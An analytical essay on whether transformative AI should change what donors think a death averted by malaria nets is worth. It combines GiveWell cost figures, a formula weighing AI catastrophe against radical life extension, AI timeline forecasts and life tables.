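# Saving lives now so that people survive into a future after transformative AI

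## What a death averted is worth today, and why transformative AI might change it

Some charities prevent deaths cheaply and measurably enough that donors compare them by the cost of each death averted. Averting a death means postponing it, so the donor pays for the years between when the person would have died and when they eventually do. Most estimates of what those years are worth assume that the next sixty years will look roughly like the last sixty.

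Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and science at least as much as the industrial revolution did, could make that assumption wrong in either direction. It might lead to medicine that lets people alive today live for centuries. It might also lead to the death of nearly everyone, in which case a child saved this year would gain only a few more years of life.

### What averting a death costs

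Most public figures for the cost of saving a life come from GiveWell, an American non-profit that researches charities and directs donors' money to the ones it rates most cost-effective. A table in GiveWell (2021), last updated in January 2025, gives $5,500 for malaria nets from the Against Malaria Foundation, $4,500 for seasonal malaria medicine, $4,500 for payments that encourage parents to vaccinate infants, and $3,500 for vitamin A supplements. These are averages over grants from 2021 to 2023, rounded up to the nearest $500. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a tenth of their income, cites a GiveWell average of $5,000 for the two malaria charities over 2022–2024.

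The newest large grant is a little cheaper per death averted. In May 2026 GiveWell approved $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), its largest grant so far, and GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) gives an expected 67,000 deaths averted. Dividing the grant by that number gives about $4,100 per death averted, a cruder figure than GiveWell's own cost per life saved. The DRC is also an unusually favourable place to fund nets, because malaria there would kill about 0.88% of under-fives each year without them. A round $5,000 is a fair figure for 2026. The 25th to 75th percentile range of GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimate for the DRC grant spans nearly a factor of four, so the difference between $4,100 and $5,500 is small compared with the uncertainty.

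Dividing the totals in GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* is a poor way to estimate the cost of saving a life. GiveWell directed $427 million that year and expects to save about 86,000 lives, and the ratio happens to be almost exactly $5,000. But GiveWell counted lives only for grants aimed mainly at reducing deaths, while the $427 million also paid for other things.

GiveWell's grant page *Against Malaria Foundation*, for an earlier award of December 2024, shows how such a number is calculated, using Nigeria as an example. At $20.20 for each child under five reached, a million dollars covers about 49,500 children. GiveWell guesses that 22% of them would have slept under a net anyway, which leaves about 38,500. Each of those gets 1.2 years of effective protection. Malaria would otherwise kill 0.68% of them each year, and GiveWell estimates that nets cut that by 55%. This gives about 170 deaths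 averted, at $5,875 each. After further adjustments, GiveWell arrives at about $4,300 per life saved.

The least certain input is the death rate. GiveWell's range for it, 0.34% to 1.02%, is enough by itself to move the programme from 7 to 22 times as cost-effective as handing out cash. The effect of the nets is better established, though the evidence from the DRC itself is weaker than GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* suggests with a heading saying that nets significantly reduce child deaths in the country. The analysis compared children born just after a net campaign in their province with children born just before. GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* reports that mortality was 1.3 percentage points lower for children born in the year after a campaign, with a 95% interval from 2.8 points lower to 0.3 points higher. That result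 is suggestive on its own, but most of the support comes from a systematic review of net studies across several countries. It seems safe to say that nets save lives, but the exact number is uncertain.

The people saved are mostly small children. The World Health Organization estimates that malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024, more than 70% of them African children under five. But people over five are a larger minority than fundraising appeals usually suggest. GiveWell expected the December 2024 grant to avert about 17,000 deaths among children under five and another 10,000 among older children and adults. Age matters here because a forty-year-old has fewer remaining years in which transformative AI could arrive.

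### What a saved child gains

A child who survives malaria in one of these countries can expect to live about sixty more years. This is a round assumption, and a few years more or less would change little in what follows.

GiveWell measures everything in one unit, the value of doubling one person's consumption for one year. It values averting the death of a newborn at 84 units and that of a child aged five to nine at 134, with the value falling gradually at older ages. A newborn gets a lower weight than a six-year-old despite having more life ahead, so the weights must depend on more than remaining years. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) describes how staff used to set these weights. Some considered life expectancy along with how personhood develops with age, the grief a death causes and what people contribute economically.

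The weights do depend on years of life, however. To value a year lived with disability, GiveWell (2025) divided the value of averting a death at each age by the average years remaining at that age, then averaged the results to get 2.3. Dividing the value for a five-year-old, 134, by 2.3 gives 58 years, which is close to sixty, though this is a rough check because 2.3 is an average over all ages.

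In the Nigerian example, the average weight for a death under five is 116. Averting the 170 deaths is therefore worth about 19,700 units per million dollars, which GiveWell equates, before adjustments, to six times the value of cash transfers. Doubling the weight would raise that multiple to twelve. For a donor using GiveWell's method, the question about AI is therefore whether 116 is still the right weight. This is hard to answer because GiveWell based the weight on several considerations, and only one of them is length of life.

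### The argument for a higher value

Two more terms are needed. Radical life extension is medicine that slows, stops or reverses ageing enough to add many decades or centuries of healthy life. Arrival is the date when medicine made possible by transformative AI can reach the person in question, which may be years after the AI itself exists. The argument then has four premises:

1. Transformative AI may come within the lifetime of someone whose death a donor could avert today.
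2. It may bring radical life extension, and enough abundance to make very long lives good ones.
3. That person may actually receive these things.
4. A death before arrival forfeits them.

If all four hold, the donor buys the child sixty ordinary years plus a chance at "post-arrival years", meaning the expected years of life a survivor has after arrival if radical life extension works and reaches them. Even a one-in-ten chance of 600 further years adds sixty expected years, as many as the child would have had anyway.

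The fourth premise is close to a truism, unless there is some way of reviving the dead. The first is less demanding than it sounds when the person saved is a small child. A two-year-old saved in 2028 who lives sixty more years is still alive in 2088, so arrival could come decades after the first transformative systems and still fall within that life. The main uncertainty is in the second premise, which is about biology, and the third, which is about politics and money.

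The doubt about access comes up in an undated online discussion, *Should recent ai progress change the plans of people*, which was mainly about programmes to raise incomes. One participant said that people have to believe AI will go well for poor people in developing countries, not just that it will go well overall, and that earlier technological booms did not lift everyone equally. Another replied that the industrial revolution probably did more to lift people in poorer countries out of poverty than any known health programme. The first participant conceded the overall effect but said it had taken a considerable time. That delay matters here because a treatment for ageing that reached Kinshasa eighty years after San Francisco would come too late for nearly everyone whom a malaria net saves this decade.

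The argument also applies differently to two kinds of charity. Donors value life-saving programmes, such as malaria nets, mainly for the deaths they avert. Income-raising programmes, such as cash transfers or treating children for intestinal worms, get their value mainly from higher consumption. If AI makes everyone rich, extra income twenty years from now may be worth very little, while being alive then may be worth a great deal.

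### The argument for a lower value

Catastrophe, meaning an outcome of transformative AI in which nearly everyone dies, would instead reduce the value of averting a death today. If it came in 2040, the two-year-old saved in 2028 would have gained twelve years of life instead of the ordinary sixty, and the donation would have done much less good than GiveWell's figures imply. Donations for cash transfers or schools would also have done less good, because their benefits would have ended when the recipients died.

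Catastrophe can take away at most the sixty ordinary years, but a good outcome, meaning one in which a given survivor actually receives radical life extension, could add several times that. Averting a death can therefore be worth more than it would be without transformative AI even if the good outcome is less likely than catastrophe. How much less likely it can be depends on the number of post-arrival years and how much a donor values them. The break-even ratio is how likely the good outcome must be, relative to catastrophe, for averting a death to be worth as much as it would be without transformative AI.

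There are also many possible outcomes between the extremes. AI may transform the economy without anyone solving ageing, or treatments for ageing may exist but stay out of reach. Some of these futures would be bad in other ways, through war or oppression, but in many of them the saved child lives about sixty years and the ordinary estimate still applies.

### Where the argument comes from

The core idea appears in Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), though the paper is mostly about the far future. Bostrom mainly argues that a utilitarian who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible should care far more about whether humanity survives to settle space than about when it does so. He estimates that cutting the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would justify a delay of over ten million years.

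Bostrom then asked what changes on a person-affecting view, which judges outcomes by what they do for people who exist or will exist anyway. (An impersonal view counts the total good in the world, whoever enjoys it, including people who exist only because of our choices.) If nobody now alive will live to see the far future, extinction would cut an average of about 40 years from each of roughly six billion lives. That would be a disaster on the same broad scale as poverty or disease, with no automatic priority over them. But Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance of breakthroughs such as a halt to ageing within our lifetimes below, say, 1%. If advanced technology could give people perhaps billions of subjective years, even a 1% chance is worth an enormous amount in expectation. On this view, he wrote, "it is crucial that extant people be saved".

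He concluded that the person-affecting utilitarian should want technology to come quickly, and should weigh the risk of people dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. He did not go on to recommend malaria nets, but his argument extends easily to charity, because a child who dies of malaria in 2028 misses the future just as much as a pensioner who dies of old age the year before the technology arrives. This extension relies on his assumption about whom we owe things to. On an impersonal view, a civilisation able to create vast numbers of happy people loses little of its total value when one particular person is missing. A participant in the undated discussion raised a similar worry. They granted that saving lives might be worth more if survivors could one day have their minds copied onto computers, but doubted that this made a strong case when people would be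 so easy to duplicate.

The idea entered debates about actual donations in 2022, through GiveWell's discount rate. GiveWell gives less weight to later benefits, at that time by 4% a year, and part of the rate covered the chance that some major change would make its forecasts irrelevant. In online discussions among effective altruists, who try to find the uses of money that do the most good, critics said this part was too small given how soon transformative AI might come. That is a fair criticism of programmes whose benefits are extra wages decades from now. Others answered that for life-saving programmes only extinction or global catastrophe should count against the benefit, since someone who lived through the change might live far longer than expected. In early 2026 Cleo Nardo set out a model comparing programmes that save lives with those that raise later wages.

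### What funders count

The two obvious funders to check do not seem to count years lived after transformative AI arrives in their published estimates. GiveWell (2017), an account of its cost-effectiveness work updated in April 2025, describes a main model of direct or easily measured effects, plus rough percentage adjustments for things like drug resistance and herd immunity. It does not mention life extension through AI. In its autumn 2026 blog posts, GiveWell treats AI as a tool for checking its own research.

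The evidence on Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is thinner. It paid $212 million of the DRC grant, which Coefficient Giving (2026) justified on the ordinary ground that nets are among the cheapest known ways to save a child's life. It said it was raising its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations to $1 billion mainly because it expects more future giving from its own donors and others. A press release is a poor source for moral weights, and staff at either organisation may have done the calculation privately. GiveWell accepts that donors may disagree with it about the value of averting a death relative to raising someone's income, and it publishes its models, so a donor who finds the four premises plausible can replace the 116 with a larger number and see how much the result changes.

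## Setting up the calculation

Before estimating a value to replace GiveWell's 116, we need to estimate how many years a saved child can expect to live if transformative AI may come. Five numbers determine that estimate, and most disagreements about the argument are about one of them.

### The formula

- L is the person's ordinary remaining years, meaning how long they would live without transformative AI.
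- T is the number of years until arrival.
- e is the chance of catastrophe.
- g is the chance of the good outcome for this particular person.
- Z is the number of post-arrival years they then have.

Both e and g are conditional on transformative AI coming and the person being alive to see it. They need not add up to 100%, because many outcomes fall in between.

Suppose a child saved today does live until arrival. That child gets T years whatever happens next. After that, catastrophe adds nothing, the good outcome adds Z years, and anything else leaves the L − T ordinary years still to come. Weighting each outcome by its chance gives:

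Expected years = T + gZ + (1 − e − g)(L − T)

For example, if L = 60, T = 5 and Z = 1,400, and e and g are both 10%, the formula gives 5 + 140 + 44 = 189 years. Listing the outcomes one by one gives the same total.

| Outcome | Chance | Years lived from now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 10% | 5 | 0.5 |
| Good outcome | 10% | 1,405 | 140.5 |
| Neither | 80% | 60 | 48 |
| Expected years | | | 189 |

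Setting L at sixty years assumes that each saved child goes on to have an average life expectancy. *Are our Top Charities saving the same lives each year?* explains that GiveWell's model of seasonal malaria medicine assumes this too, and treats the next year's round as saving different children. GiveWell's researchers have long wondered whether this overstates the benefit. If the same frail children need saving every year, several averted deaths add up to only one long life, and each adds less than sixty years.

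The 1,400 comes from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), which assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country. Setting T at five years is only an illustration, and would be very early for a new treatment to reach a Congolese village. An early date makes the loss from a catastrophe large, because the child loses 55 of the sixty years. It also avoids having to guess how many saved children die of something else first.

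The formula uses one date for both the catastrophe and the medicine's arrival, though the medicine could easily reach a poor country decades after AI had become dangerous. Separate dates are easy to add, but they change the result little when Z is long. If the catastrophe would come in five years and the medicine in thirty, the expected total in the example rises from 189 years to 191.5, because a survivor's 1,400 years start and end later. This assumes the child is still alive in thirty years, which is less likely than being alive in five.

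### When transformative AI does not come in time

Some people think transformative AI will not come within the lifetime of a child saved today. Call the chance that it does p. The full estimate is then a mixture:

Expected years = p × [T + gZ + (1 − e − g)(L − T)] + (1 − p) × L

With p at 50%, the example gives half of 189 plus half of 60, or about 125 years. Subtracting L from the mixture shows how far transformative AI moves the ordinary estimate:

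Change = p × [g(Z − (L − T)) − e(L − T)]

The chance p multiplies the whole bracket, so scepticism about AI timelines is a reason to make the adjustment smaller, but it doesn't help decide whether the adjustment should be upwards or downwards. Someone who gives transformative AI only a 5% chance of arriving in time, and otherwise accepts the example, should add about six years to the ordinary sixty.

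The chance of living until arrival should also multiply only the change, because L is an average that already includes children who die young. If 95% of saved children are alive after five years, the gain of 129 years in the example becomes about 123. Multiplying all 189 years by 95% would count the risk of dying before arrival twice. Strictly, L − T should also be replaced by the ordinary remaining years of someone who has already survived T years, which is a little more than 55, but the difference is small.

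### The break-even ratio

Averting a death adds as many expected years as it would without transformative AI when the formula equals L:

T + gZ + (1 − e − g)(L − T) = L

Taking T from both sides and collecting the terms in L − T leaves gZ = (e + g)(L − T). Moving the part that contains g to the left gives g(Z − (L − T)) = e(L − T), and dividing gives the break-even ratio:

g/e = (L − T) / (Z − (L − T))

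The numerator is what the child loses in a catastrophe. The denominator is what the child gains from the good outcome, beyond the years they would have had anyway. If g/e is above this ratio, the ordinary figure of sixty years is too low an estimate of what the donor is buying, and if g/e is below it, the figure is too high.

In the example the ratio is 55/1,345, or about 0.04, so the good outcome needs to be only about one twenty-fourth as likely as catastrophe. A donor who puts catastrophe at 10% needs the good outcome to have a probability of at least 0.4%, and one who puts it at 50% needs about 2%. The second donor would fall short with g at 1%, since the formula gives 5 + 14 + 27 = 46 years.

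Forty-six years is 77% of the expected sixty, and a malaria net that does 77% of the good a donor expected may still be the best option available. That depends on how catastrophe and abundance would affect the alternatives, which a formula for one child's lifespan doesn't cover.

A later arrival lowers the ratio. With Z still at 1,400, the ratio is 0.03 if T is twenty years and about 0.015 if T is forty, because a catastrophe forty years from now takes only twenty ordinary years from a child who would have lived sixty. But fewer of the saved children live to see a later arrival, so the gain reaches fewer people even though the break-even test is easier to pass.

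Solving the formula for Z gives the length of post-arrival life needed to break even, which is (L − T)(1 + e/g). If catastrophe and the good outcome are equally likely, this is 110 years. If catastrophe is fifty times as likely, it is about 2,800 years, twice Bostrom's figure.

### Why the good outcome dominates

In the example, 140 of the 189 years come from g × Z. Raising g, the probability of the good outcome, by one percentage point adds about 13.5 years, while raising e, the probability of catastrophe, by one point removes about half a year. Raising e from 10% to 20% therefore removes about 5.5 years, less than half of what raising g from 1% to 2% adds.

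Everything changes when Z is modest. Suppose the medicine gives 120 years after arrival, which would still be a remarkable achievement. The break-even ratio rises from 0.04 to 55/65, or about 0.85, so the good outcome has to be nearly as likely as catastrophe. Expected years with L = 60 and T = 5 are then:

| Chance of catastrophe (e) | Chance of good outcome (g) | Z = 1,400 | Z = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
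| 10% | 10% | 189 | 61 |
| 50% | 10% | 167 | 39 |
| 50% | 1% | 46 | 33 |
| 80% | 5% | 83 | 19 |

In the top row, reducing post-arrival years from 1,400 to 120 lowers the result from three times the ordinary figure to almost exactly the ordinary figure. Below about 55 post-arrival years there is no break-even, because the medicine would give the child fewer years than they would have had anyway.

The bottom row is the one I'd expect to make people uneasy, but the arithmetic is right.

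In the row with an 80% chance of catastrophe, four in five children die within five years, but the expected lifespan is 83 years, well above the 60 expected without transformative AI. The average is this high because one child in twenty lives for 1,400 years. The typical child still does far worse than a child in a world without transformative AI. A donor who cares about the average should therefore give more weight to averting deaths, and one who cares about what most likely happens to the child should give less.

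The total is also only as reliable as g. If the probability of catastrophe is 50%, raising g from 1% to 10% raises the total from 46 years to 167, and nobody has evidence good enough to tell those two values of g apart with confidence. Bostrom warns readers not to fixate on the specific numbers in his paper, and the same advice applies here. The formula is better for showing which conclusions follow from a donor's beliefs than for producing a figure to quote.

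Because so much of the total comes from being alive at arrival, even a short postponement of death can be worth a lot. For example, a treatment might keep a patient alive for only five years unless new medicine turns up. Without transformative AI, it adds five years. With g at 10% and Z at 1,400, it adds 5 + 140 = 145 years. For this reason, a commenter on Tristan Cook's *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* suggested HIV therapy for a year rather than a lifetime, or cheaper nets that wear out sooner, but admitted to not having thought about the actual costs. The value of such measures depends heavily on T, since five years of protection is worth little if arrival takes thirty.

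A donor could convert years into GiveWell's units by scaling its weight of 116 in proportion. Multiplying 116 by 189/60 gives about 365, which would raise the Nigerian nets from six times the value of cash to about nineteen. Nineteen comes from the most generous reading of the example, which assumes that GiveWell's weight depends only on length of life (it doesn't), that a year in the distant future counts as much as one in childhood, and that the value of the cash stays the same.

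### Bostrom's version of the same sum

The closest published calculation is Bostrom's, though it addresses a different question. He compares how many more years people alive today could expect to live if superintelligence were launched now or never. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without it and 1,400 with it, and that launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once. Launching gives more expected years if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any x below 97%.

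This is the break-even formula with T = 0, L = 40 and no middle outcomes. The good outcome must then be at least 40/1,360, or about 0.03, times as likely as catastrophe, which matches a 2.9% chance of the good outcome and a 97.1% chance of catastrophe. The formula also matches Bostrom's result for a modest Z. When life expectancy rises only from forty years to sixty, his highest acceptable risk drops to 33.3%. The formula gives 40/20, so the good outcome must be twice as likely as catastrophe, which is the same threshold.

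The forty years are an average over the world's population. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting the median age, a little over thirty, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73. A saved toddler has more years to lose, and using sixty instead of forty lowers the highest acceptable risk slightly, to 95.7%.

Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) had already reached a similar view. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that it would be rational for selfish actors who value their own survival to accept even more risk. Several people who discussed Bostrom's paper online objected to this. One of them, Oliver Habryka, compared the person-affecting stance to that of someone willing to kill anyone who stood in the way of their own immortality.

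In the same discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, another reader reran the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, the best launch date moved from eight months away to eleven years away.

These objections are much weaker against a donor than against someone deciding whether to launch. A launch exposes everyone to the risk, including future generations, so leaving future generations out of the calculation changes the answer. A malaria net doesn't change the chance of catastrophe, so the donor can take e as given. The donation changes only whether one more child is alive when transformative AI arrives. Someone can find Bostrom's conclusion about launching appalling and still use the same arithmetic to value the net.

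### Mistakes that change the answer

A single raised life expectancy for the child may be right as an average, but it is a bad input for any further step in the calculation. In the discussion under *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, a 2022 forum post, its author suggested that the best guess for someone alive today might be over a hundred years, and perhaps far more. Suppose a donor sees no value in years beyond the next hundred. Applying that cap to each outcome in the first example gives 0.5 + 48 + 10 = 58.5 years, slightly less than the ordinary sixty. Applying it to the average of 189 instead gives 100, which makes a small loss look like a large gain.

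Using an average arrival date can also mislead. Suppose a forecaster thinks transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in 5 years or in 95. The average is 50 years, which is within a saved child's 60 remaining years, but there is a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives after the child has died. The calculation should use T = 5 and p = 50%.

Another mistake is to treat everything short of catastrophe as the good outcome. Bostrom does this openly to keep the model simple, which suits a paper about the most that people alive today could gain but does not suit a donor. Bostrom's fuller model multiplies the chance of surviving the wait by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and by 1,400 years, then adds the years people live while waiting. With a five-year wait and a fixed 10% risk of catastrophe, it gives about 1,117 years. The example above has the same risk but gives 189 years. The results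 differ because Bostrom's model gives the good outcome to 90% of people and the example gives it to 10%. The gap would be wider if Bostrom's model did not also count deaths during the wait.

The same mistake can also make the estimate too low. A pessimist who gives the good outcome a 1% chance and catastrophe the remaining 99% gets 19 years, but would get 46 with catastrophe at 50%.

One way to estimate g is to multiply the probabilities of its parts. Suppose there is an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, a 50% chance that radical life extension follows, and a 25% chance that it reaches this child in time. Then g is 10%, much lower than the 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

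The middle outcomes also need care, because the formula credits all of them with an ordinary life. One commenter on Bostrom's paper objected that it leaves out futures worse than death, such as a powerful few using AI to hold everyone else in inescapable servitude. Medicine that can extend good lives can also extend terrible ones. If 10% of the probability moves from the middle outcomes to 1,400 years that are as bad as ordinary years are good, the result in the example falls from 189 to about 44. I think most people would put the chance well below 10%, but a donor who relies on very long good lives has no obvious reason to ignore very long bad ones.

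Another commenter asked why the paper gave so little attention to biotechnology that might defeat ageing without superintelligence. That possibility belongs in L. Such biotechnology would make averting a death more valuable even if transformative AI never comes, so a donor who expects it should raise L for that case rather than credit the extra years to AI.

Counting one risk twice is the easiest mistake to miss, because each step looks reasonable by itself. Forecasts of catastrophe often give the overall chance that AI causes it by some date, which already accounts for the chance that AI doesn't become transformative. If that overall chance is 10% and p is 50%, then e is 20%. Using 10% for e in the mixture formula multiplies it by p again and halves the risk. The same mistake can happen with access to treatment. A donor who has already cut g to a quarter because most poor people may never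 get the treatment would count that risk twice by also cutting Z from 1,400 to 350. Doing both lowers the example's result from 189 years to 84.

A discount rate can already include some of the risk of an AI catastrophe. In 2022 GiveWell's 4% rate had three parts: 1.7% because people would be richer later, 0.9% for compounding benefits other than money, and 1.4% for uncertainty about events such as catastrophe, political instability or major economic change. Over sixty years the 1.4% alone removes more than half of a benefit's value. A donor who starts from a figure discounted in this way and then subtracts for an AI catastrophe counts part of that risk twice. Removing the 1.4%, or at least the part of it that stands for AI, before putting e in avoids this.

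*GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* took a forecast of a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040, equivalent to 3.8% a year, and proposed a total discount rate of about 7%. This treats every year after transformative AI as lost, which for a saved life amounts to setting e at 100% and g at zero. At 3.8% a year, a sixty-year life counts as about 23 years. One commenter on the post suggested discounting only for extinction or global catastrophe, which is what e does in the formula.

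## Estimating whether a saved person lives until arrival

The formula uses p, the chance that transformative AI comes within the person's ordinary lifetime, and T, the number of years until it arrives. Forecasts give rough values for both. Life tables, which list the chance of dying at each age, then show what share of people of a given age would still be alive after T years.

### When transformative AI might come

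Current forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive run from next year to the end of the century, partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they are predicting different events.

The earliest dates come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably exist in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean a system so capable that a company would rather keep it and dismiss its human researchers than have the world's best researchers without AI. They estimate a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

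They moved their dates mainly because of a report from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Even the forecasters' own most aggressive model had put the chance of an effect this large by November 2026 below 4%. The forecasters don't yet know why the model was wrong, which is a reason to expect their dates to move again. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

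Demis Hassabis, who founded the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). As of late October 2026, about 1,900 people on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, had put the first general AI system at November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036.

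Other groups expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expert's date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date is 2047. Multiplying the experts' chances by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

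Forecasts of AI progress can depend heavily on how the question is worded. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports a survey of 1,580 AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in December 2024. The respondents gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but a 50% chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. The two events sound nearly the same, and the researchers who ran the survey could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

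| Source | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| Free Press Journal, on Hassabis | AGI | 2028–2029 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | 2030 |
| Portfolio, on AI researchers | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
| Portfolio, on AI researchers | Every occupation automated | 2098 |

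Recent track records favour the earlier dates. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and only the heads of AI companies overestimated it, slightly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, for example, the panel expected the best AI systems to complete software tasks of three to four hours, with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026. One system reached three hours while the survey was still open.

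But those are forecasts of what AI can do over a few months. Someone can be right about the next benchmark and wrong about when AI will change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. It seems reasonable to spread the probability of that change over the 2030s and 2040s, with some earlier and some much later or never.

### From the AI to the medicine

Arrival would come later than any of these dates. Researchers would still have to find treatments for ageing, test them on people and manufacture them, and someone would have to pay to deliver them to the villages where malaria charities work. Trials may be slow even if AI speeds up the research, because it takes years to find out whether a treatment extends people's lives.

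Forecasters on Metaculus expect some of these gaps to be long. They estimate 28 months between the first weakly general AI and the first superintelligent one, with a range from about eight months to almost ten years. They also expect infectious diseases to be killing about 71 people per 100,000 a year five years after AGI. At their forecast population of 8.79 billion, that is about 6.2 million deaths a year, ten times as many as malaria causes now. Only 14 people answered the infectious disease question, so the forecast is weak evidence against the idea that AGI would end diseases of poverty within a year or two.

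The examples below assume that arrival comes ten years after AGI, which is a guess. A donor who expects a longer delay can add the difference to T.

### Who would still be alive

The UN Statistics Division's *Probability of dying in the five year interval following specified age (5qx)* has figures for Malawi, where malaria is common, for 2018. A man of 40 had a 4.07% chance of dying before 45, then a 4.9% chance of dying before 50, and so on. Multiplying the chances of surviving each interval gives the chance of living for longer periods. Averaging men and women produces this table:

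| Age now | Alive in 5 years | Alive in 15 years | Alive in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 97% | 93% |
| 40 | 97% | 88% | 67% |
| 70 | 84% | 44% | about 5% |

The UN gives a single figure for all deaths under five, so the row for the two-year-old assumes that a quarter of those deaths happen after the second birthday. Assuming half would lower each number in that row by about one percentage point. The Malawian figures stop at age 95, so the 5% assumes that the risk of death keeps rising at the same pace after that.

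These figures hold 2018 death rates fixed for decades, so they are too pessimistic if health in Malawi keeps improving. They are probably too optimistic for some other countries. Calculations from UN life tables on GeoRank imply that half of Nigerians aged 30 will die before about 70, whereas in the Malawian figures almost two-thirds of 30-year-olds live that long. A 40-year-old Nigerian's chance of living thirty more years is therefore closer to a half than to two-thirds. The difference matters less for small children, since nearly all of the extra adult deaths come after the thirty years in the table.

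To combine survival with the forecasts, take the low, middle and high dates from Metaculus (2028, 2030 and 2036), treat them as equally likely and add ten years to each. Then do the same with the Forecasting Research Institute dates of 2039, 2050 and 2065, and multiply by the 80% chance that AGI comes before 2100 at all. The results are rough chances of living until arrival:

| Age now | Metaculus dates | Forecasting Research Institute dates |
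|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 72% |
| 40 | 88% | 42% |
| 70 | 45% | 5% |

The child's chance is lower in the second column mostly because of the 20% chance that AGI doesn't come this century. If AGI does come, about 90% of the two-year-olds are still alive when it arrives, even with the later dates. For the 70-year-old, the main problem is the risk of dying before AGI arrives.

### What shorter timelines change

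For the children whom malaria charities save, short timelines mostly do not make averting deaths now more valuable, though people sometimes say they do. The table below applies the formula with the earlier illustrative inputs (a 10% chance of catastrophe, a 10% chance of the good outcome and 1,400 post-arrival years) and accounts for the chance of dying before arrival. It assumes that transformative AI arrives.

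| Age now | Ordinary years left | Arrival in 5 years | Arrival in 15 years | Arrival in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 187 | 187 | 185 |
| 40 | 36 | 165 | 155 | 128 |
| 70 | 14 | 130 | 76 | 21 |

Bringing arrival forward from thirty years to five adds 109 expected years for the 70-year-old and 37 for the 40-year-old, but only two or three for the toddler, who would almost certainly be alive in either case. Shorter timelines help the toddler mainly by raising p, because they make it more likely that transformative AI arrives at all.

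Under pessimistic assumptions, shorter timelines make saving the child less valuable. If catastrophe has a 50% chance and the good outcome a 1% chance, the child has about 59 expected years when arrival is thirty years away, compared with the 46 calculated earlier for arrival five years away.

The usual priority for saving the young also depends on when transformative AI arrives. With ordinary life expectancies, preventing a two-year-old's death adds about four times as many years of life as preventing a 70-year-old's. If AI arrives in five years, it adds only 1.4 times as many. If AI arrives in thirty years, it adds nearly nine times as many, because the child will probably live to see the new medicine and the 70-year-old will not. The ratio exceeds the ordinary one only if arrival is more than about twenty years away.

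If transformative AI arrives soon, the gap in value between saving a child and saving an old person narrows, but rarely by enough to redirect a donation. If nets avert a child's death for $5,000, a programme for 70-year-olds would ordinarily have to avert a death for about $1,200 to save as many years of life per dollar. With arrival in five years, it could cost up to about $3,500 per death averted and still match nets. That is still cheaper than the programmes GiveWell recommends for children, and there is no obvious reason to expect treating the diseases of old age to cost so little. The larger effect is on programmes that already save people of several ages, such as nets, because saving an adult becomes almost as valuable as saving a child.

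The row for the 70-year-old is also the least reliable. It assumes that medicine would help an 85-year-old as much as a 17-year-old, which requires treatments that reverse ageing, since treatments that only slowed it would mostly benefit the young. The survival figures are also averages, and a 70-year-old whom a programme has just saved from dying is likely to be frailer than others that age.

### Whether the same children need saving again

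The 98% chance that a two-year-old lives five more years is also an average, and the children whom nets and medicines save may be unusually likely to die in that time. GiveWell calls this problem "repetitive saving" and studied it for nets, seasonal malaria medicine and vitamin A, which all reach the same children repeatedly before they turn five.

GiveWell models a programme that gives a million children medicine to halve their 0.5% annual risk of dying from malaria. This averts 2,500 deaths a year, or 12,500 over five years. In the worst case, the medicine saves the same 2,500 children every year, so the programme keeps only 2,500 alive, 80% fewer than in the model.

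GiveWell thinks the true overstatement is around 10%, for two reasons. First, malaria kills mostly very young children. In GiveWell's revised model, the risk of dying from it falls from 1.13% in the first year of life to 0.10% in the fifth, so the programme prevents most deaths early and has fewer chances to save the same child twice. Second, the children most at risk change somewhat from year to year, as malaria flares up in different places.

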